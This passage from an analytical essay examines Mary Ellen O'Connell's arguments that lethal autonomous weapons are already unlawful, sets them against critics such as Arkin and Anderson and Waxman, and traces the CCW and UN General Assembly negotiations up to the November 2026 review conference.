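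She concludes from this that governments must treat these weapons as potentially indiscriminate, which is a ground for banning a weapon under the CCW. But unpredictability does not by itself show that a weapon is indiscriminate. She quotes the researcher Arthur Holland Michel in support, but he was writing about the unrestricted use of a completely unpredictable weapon. Engineers can test how often a program makes mistakes and stop it from learning further once it is in service, although it may still behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar conditions. The argument also does not apply to an autonomous weapon with simple fixed software, such as one that homes in on radar signals.

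An autonomous weapon could also start an armed conflict. O'Connell argues that nobody can know whether a learning system will resort to force in violation of the UN Charter, and that its programmers may have mistaken views about when force is lawful. She thinks the talks in Geneva miss this problem because the CCW is concerned with indiscriminate killing and unnecessary suffering. A weapon roaming near a border could cause an incident that two governments then escalate. Human crews could do the same, but they can also notice that something is wrong and hold their fire.

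O'Connell says that the missing conscience would rule out these weapons even if engineers solved the problem of unpredictability. Humanitarian law requires commanders to oversee operations or face criminal liability, and she thinks the US standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" falls short of that duty. She prefers the conditions that the computer scientist Noel Sharkey set out for meaningful human control. The person in control must have:

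1. full awareness of the context and situation of the specific attack;
2. the ability to perceive unexpected changes;
3. the power to suspend or abort the attack;
4. time to deliberate on its significance.

She says that control at this level amounts to a ban on autonomous weapons. The last two conditions resemble the near-time decision she proposed in 2014, and they raise similar difficulties for missiles that can't be called back after launch. She also says that Sharkey's standard meets the requirements of humanitarian law. It probably exceeds them, because many lawful attacks with ordinary artillery would fail the first condition.

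Her argument about dignity is the most distinctive part of the essay. She objects to what she calls mechanised killing and compares it to the slaughter of cattle, which she says robots now do as standard practice in the United States. That is inaccurate, since workers in American beef plants generally stun the animals with bolt guns, but her comparison doesn't depend on that claim. She argues that a machine would process a human being without anyone considering that a person was about to die. A computer can imitate compassion but cannot feel it, and she thinks that even a deeply impaired human who decides badly shows the victim more respect than a machine does.

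Many people share the intuition, though it's unclear how much it would comfort the victim. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians, O'Connell's position would commit her to saying that dignity matters more than the additional lives saved, but she does not say so explicitly.

### Whether existing law already forbids these weapons

The two texts give different accounts of the law. In 2014, O'Connell wrote that existing law offered some support for a ban, but the legal case rested on "inference and analogy". She called the core norm "a new one" and wanted a treaty to establish it, although she thought negotiations alone could help create a customary rule. In 2023, she wrote that existing principles were "fully sufficient" to make the use of these weapons unlawful. She no longer considered a treaty necessary, and thought its main purpose would be to reinforce the law and educate technologists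 and the people who buy their inventions.

O'Connell told the Carnegie Council panel in March 2022 that the weapons would be "inherently illegal to use". This was eight months before the launch of ChatGPT, which features prominently in the 2023 essay, so the launch doesn't explain the change. She gave the panel two reasons, human dignity and the lack of adequate oversight of learning programs, and repeated both in the essay.

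The argument can be partly reconciled. Weapons that kill indiscriminately were unlawful well before 2014. If O'Connell came to believe that learning systems are unpredictable enough to count as indiscriminate, she applied an old rule to new facts. Her 2014 rule was also more specific than the principles in the essay, because it limited the time between a decision and a death. A general duty to respect human dignity could exist before anyone had worked out such a limit, and a treaty could still usefully set one.

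The argument from conscience is harder to reconcile with the 2014 chapter. O'Connell bases the 2023 prohibition on natural law norms that do not change. If those norms require a human conscience in each decision to kill, they already did in 2014, and the core norm was not new. Either the chapter understated the existing law or the essay overstates it. The chapter's position is easier to defend to a government lawyer, who will ask which treaty or customary rule requires a human decision at the moment of attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also sees a gap in the law, arguing that existing rules govern human decisions but fail to capture the new realities of digital warfare.

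The later position has a practical advantage. If only a treaty could make these weapons unlawful, governments that block it could keep using them legally, whereas O'Connell can say they are already breaking the law. But her position also gives states less reason to spend years negotiating a treaty that, by her account, would mostly restate their obligations.

### Talks on autonomous weapons

O'Connell was lecturing on the subject well before the 2023 essay. She spoke at Brookings in April 2018. Ten months later, she was due to speak at the Asser Winter Academy in The Hague (Gray, 2019, *Professor Mary Ellen O'Connell to speak about artificial intelligence at The Hague*). She told Notre Dame Law School beforehand that researchers were moving "relentlessly" from remotely piloted weapons to fully autonomous robots. She said the next step would be swarms of tiny robots that could count as weapons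 of mass destruction.

In February 2023, she was to give a keynote address, "What AI Must Learn About the Use of Lethal Force", at an academic forum during the first international summit on responsible military AI, also in The Hague. According to the Kroc Institute (2023), she planned to call for a strong rule on meaningful human control and a requirement that learning programs in weapons systems use only data on "authentic law". The second demand is hard to reconcile with a total ban, because it assumes that militaries will put learning programs in weapons. It makes more sense for software that advises a human operator, which Sharkey's conditions would still allow.

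The Dutch government appointed her to its Global Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain for 2023 to 2025. Her profile on the commission's website, HCSS's *GC REAIM Commissioner*, lists two of her articles, *Seductive Drones* and the 2023 essay.

At the Vienna conference on autonomous weapons in April 2024, O'Connell was on a panel about how the handling of these weapons will shape people's future relationship with technology. The programme in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* also lists Harold Koh, who defended the legality of drone strikes in 2010, on a panel about human control and accountability. Officials from 144 countries attended. Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation*, reported broad support for regulation but no agreement on its form.

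O'Connell's press comments from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern force that people ordered.

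## The case against a ban, and where the two sides part

The best-known objection to a ban begins with the fact that people who order force also panic and take revenge. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. He relied partly on a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect.

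A robot doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself, so it could wait for better evidence about a target. It would feel no fear or anger, and it could combine information from more sensors than a person can follow. Arkin designed software he called an "ethical governor", which blocks any shot that would break a programmed rule. He didn't claim it was ready for battle, and he has supported a moratorium until machines can match human conduct.

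O'Connell replies that nobody can program a conscience. That does not answer Arkin's comparison, because the soldiers in the survey all had consciences and many still held views that endanger civilians. Her remarks about compassion are a stronger reply. A soldier sometimes spares an enemy he is legally entitled to kill, and a count of legal violations would not include that. Arkin's robot would commit fewer crimes of anger but would also show no mercy beyond what its rules required. Nobody has measured how often soldiers commit such crimes or show such mercy.

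Kenneth Anderson, who also defended drone strikes, wrote *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013) with Matthew Waxman, a Columbia law professor and former Pentagon official. They expect autonomy to arrive in small steps, as armies automate navigation, then tracking, then the timing of a shot, with no obvious point at which a treaty could stop it. They also argue that a ban would bind the governments most likely to use the weapons carefully and leave the others free. They propose that states instead develop common standards under existing law.

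O'Connell's near-time rule partly answers the problem of small steps, because negotiators could measure the time between a human decision and a death no matter how the software developed. But she leaves them to decide how long that interval may be, and that decision would reopen the argument.

Anderson and Waxman also reject the worry that these weapons make war too easy. Body armour also makes war less dangerous for the side that has it, and they think it is wrong to keep soldiers in danger just to make politicians hesitate. O'Connell cannot easily answer this argument, because she accepts armed drones on a lawful battlefield.

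Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013), separate the legality of a weapon from the legality of a particular use. Using a weapon that cannot recognise civilians might be lawful in a desert or on the high seas, where there may be none, but unlawful in a city. They also hold that humans never really leave the loop. O'Connell's objection about timing works well against counting the programmer as the human in the loop, but it is weaker against counting a commander who knows the area and launches the weapon ten minutes before it strikes.

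The US government made the humanitarian case in a 2018 paper for the experts discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW. It gave examples such as munitions that deactivate themselves and software that warns commanders about civilians nearby, and argued that automated targeting could make attacks more accurate. O'Connell argues that careful targeting cannot make an illegal war lawful, but this doesn't address what a state fighting a lawful war should do. A better objection is that total civilian deaths can rise even if each attack becomes more accurate. For example, if automation halves the civilian deaths in each attack but an army then carries out three times as many attacks, civilian deaths rise by half.

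Others consider a ban futile. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister of digital transformation: "We strive for full autonomy." Ukraine has a practical reason, since jamming can cut a remotely piloted drone off from its operator, while an autonomous one can continue its mission. In *Arguments for Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Cantrell (2021) adds that combat is becoming too fast for human decisions. Cantrell also notes that a medieval church council condemned the use of crossbows against Christians, though armies kept using them.

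O'Connell cites the prohibition of chemical weapons as a precedent, and it does show that states can restrict a weapon after using it. But gas drifts with the wind and troops can wear masks against it, so armies gave up less than they would by renouncing autonomous weapons. Her opponents are probably right that these weapons will spread without a treaty, though that prediction about what governments will do gives no reason to think a ban would be wrong.

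### Whether learning weapons can be predictable enough

O'Connell claims that all learning weapons are potentially indiscriminate. Her opponents answer that armies can test these weapons. Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires tests under realistic conditions and against adversaries who adapt.

If a weapon picks no wrong target in 300 independent trials, its testers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 1 percent. But this holds only for conditions like those in the trials, and an enemy will try to change them, for instance by disguising vehicles. In their foreword to a September 2025 report on military AI, the Dutch foreign and defence ministers list both dangers: a mismatch between training data and the situation on the ground, and deliberate manipulation.

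The battlefield evidence is too limited to settle the question. The three civilian deaths in Zaporizhzhia, for instance, do not by themselves show whether the software failed or did what its users expected. To compare such weapons with soldiers, investigators would need the number of attacks and the share that hit the wrong people, and armies rarely publish either.

Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has taken a narrower position than O'Connell. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Türk wants states to prohibit systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. This implies that states could allow some autonomous weapons, and it fits the evidence better than O'Connell's blanket claim. A weapon that looks for warships in open water has a much easier task than one that looks for militants in a town.

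### Whether a human decision matters in itself

Suppose an autonomous weapon killed one civilian in a battle where soldiers would have killed ten. Arkin would choose the machine, and Anderson and Waxman probably would too, since they hold that behaviour matters morally and that it makes no deep difference whether a person or a machine produces it.

Several of O'Connell's arguments, such as those about surrender and border incidents, are also about results, and good enough machines could overcome them. Her argument from dignity is that it is wrong in itself to kill someone without any human considering that death. If so, it remains wrong when fewer people die, and evidence of greater precision cannot refute the argument. But in this example, holding to the principle would mean nine more deaths, and O'Connell has not said whether any number would lead her to abandon it.

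Recent wars have also made the human side of the comparison look worse. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of reporting by *The Guardian*, cites investigative journalists as saying that the US military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. A hundred officers sharing that work equally would each have six minutes per target, and ten would each have 36 seconds.

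The danger of deferring to a computer is older than learning software. In March 2003, a US Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. If a human decision has value in itself, a person presumably has to actually make it, so O'Connell's reasoning is also an argument against people merely confirming what a computer suggests. A treaty that covered only autonomous weapons would not prohibit that practice.

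### A munition over a marked area

An example makes the standards for human control easier to compare. A commander marks an area on a map and releases a munition that circles above it for up to two hours, looking for vehicles to attack. The munition has no radio link, so nobody can call it back.

The last human decision is to release the munition, and the deaths may follow two hours later. That delay is short compared with the months or years O'Connell had in mind when she discussed programmers. But her reason for the near-time rule is that necessity can disappear at the last minute, and a driver who surrenders in the second hour has nobody to surrender to. No one has decided to attack that particular driver, either. She would almost certainly forbid the munition, and it would make no difference if the vehicles were empty, because she extends the rule to offensive attacks on property.

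The munition also fails Noel Sharkey's conditions. At release, the commander has no specific attack to be aware of, and afterwards cannot see changes or abort. The two hours do not count as time to deliberate, because the commander doesn't know what the munition has found.

Directive 3000.09 would not rule it out. The Defense Department's January 2023 revision kept the requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and a commander can exercise judgement by choosing the area, the time limit and the type of target. Under the 2023 version, a weapon should also complete its attacks within a period and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or get further instructions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

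Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to attack only "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and semi-autonomous weapons are normally exempt from that senior review. "Vehicles" is surely too broad to be a specific group, while "the tank column that left the depot this morning" probably is one, and lawyers could argue at length about the cases in between.

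The answers change with the setting and the equipment:

| Version of the munition | Near-time rule | Sharkey's conditions | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over empty desert, no radio link | Forbidden, unless two hours counts as near | Fails | Possible after senior review |
| Over a town, no radio link | Forbidden | Fails | Ruled out by the law of war if it cannot tell military vehicles from buses |
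| Live video, fires unless an operator stops it | Doubtful, because nobody decides to fire | Depends on what the operator sees and how much warning there is | Possible after senior review |
| Live video, waits for approval of each attack | Allowed | Depends on what the operator sees and how much time there is | Normally exempt from senior review |

Comparing the use of the munition over empty desert with its use over a town shows the disagreement most clearly. For the US government and for Schmitt and Thurnher, whether it is acceptable depends on who is likely to be in the area. O'Connell opposes it in both places. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the draft under discussion in Geneva called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". That wording is closer to the American standard than to hers and would probably allow the munition over the desert.

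### The talks in Geneva and New York

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. At its 2021 review conference, Russia and the United States rejected a binding agreement and proposed a code of conduct, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. Two years later, the parties asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of an instrument but left open whether it would be binding.

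The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, took up the subject at the same time. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, asking the Secretary-General to collect states' views. It also held consultations in New York in May 2025. Its resolutions can't force states to accept a treaty, but the votes show how isolated the opponents are. On 29 October 2026, its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations under the CCW (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against.

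The experts had finished their work in September. Nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines these weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Automated Decision Research counted 76 states that wanted to negotiate from the draft, 70 of them parties to the convention. It also counted 130 that supported a binding instrument in general. Automated Decision Research is part of the campaign for a treaty, but it names the states it counts.

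When the CCW's review conference opened on 16 November 2026, most participants supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how supporters weakened the proposal during the last night to win over Russia and the United States. They first gave up the word "protocol". At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three the text contained neither.

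The final text asks states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They have until 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and the instrument may be binding or optional. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the news agencies report the same outcome.

### Who blocks a ban

O'Connell wrote in 2023 that China, Russia and the United States jointly block a ban. She is right about Russia, which voted against the General Assembly's resolution that year and led the resistance in 2026.

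The United States has long opposed a binding treaty, but it voted for the 2023 resolution. By October 2026 it was voting against. Unlike the 2023 text, the later one called for negotiations, so American policy may have changed less than the vote did. Diplomats told *The Guardian* that the American delegates in November were looking for an agreement while Russia was filibustering. Even so, the United States wanted voluntary guidelines.

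China fits her description least well. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them, and it abstained on the 2023 resolution. It was not among the five states that voted against negotiations in October 2026, and the following month *The Guardian* counted it among the states open to a new protocol.

One reason to doubt this support is that China's 2018 definition covers only weapons that operate without any human intervention during the whole task, cannot be stopped once launched and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so China would give up very little under a ban. China also joined Russia, the United States and Israel in refusing to sign a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain in early 2026, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.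 O'Connell was right that none of the three supported a ban like hers, but their votes do not show the common front that "jointly" suggests.

Her list also leaves out several opponents. India voted against the 2023 resolution. In November 2026, according to *The Guardian*, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey were among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement.

### The Global Commission's report

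*Responsible by Design* (2025) is the report of GC REAIM, the Dutch-sponsored commission on military AI to which O'Connell belonged. It calls for "responsibility by design", building legal and ethical compliance into a system from the start of development and maintaining it throughout use. In its executive summary, the report also calls for informed human decisions and approaches that suit the context. In the foreword, the chair mentions red lines for AI in decisions about nuclear weapons and describes the report as a framework for integrating AI into armed forces responsibly.

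This approach aims to make military AI safer to use, which is far from the ban O'Connell wants. Even a well-designed autonomous weapon would lack the human conscience that she considers essential. A compromise was likely because the drafting committee included Denise Garcia and Thompson Chengeta, who have long supported a treaty, and Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 at the Pentagon.

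O'Connell was not on the drafting committee, but she helped lead one of the commission's workstreams. The report's statement of responsibility attributes its conclusions to the chair and commissioners together and records no reservation by her. People often sign joint reports that ask for less than they want, so this does not show that she had changed her mind. But a government lawyer could reasonably ask why someone who thinks these weapons are already illegal put her name to a report about using military AI responsibly.

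### Whether a ban without the major powers would achieve anything

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did for land mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on earlier disarmament treaties, told *The Guardian* that negotiations could take 15 months.

Supporters of this route hope that a treaty would stigmatise the weapons even in countries that refused to join. Land mines are their usual example. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty, yet its forces have hardly used antipersonnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War. But they had largely stopped before the treaty existed, so it cannot fully explain their restraint. The treaty did restrain Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states for years, but in 2025 they announced that they would leave it because they feared a Russian attack and thought they might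 need the mines.

Autonomous weapons would be harder to control by treaty, because their military value is growing and inspectors cannot easily see their software. Horowitz warned in February 2026 that UN negotiations risked becoming "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities". A treaty without Russia, Ukraine, Israel or the United States would leave out most of the countries with recent experience of AI in combat. It could still stop its members from buying or exporting the weapons, and it might complicate joint operations with allies that use them. Those gains are modest, but Anderson and Waxman are wrong if they think a ban must bind every army to be worth having.

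On O'Connell's view of the law, a weak treaty that every state signed, including the major powers, could do more damage than no treaty. One draft at the November conference would have had the new instrument mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". Rules on how to use autonomous weapons would imply that states may use them, and she has argued since 2022 that they may not.
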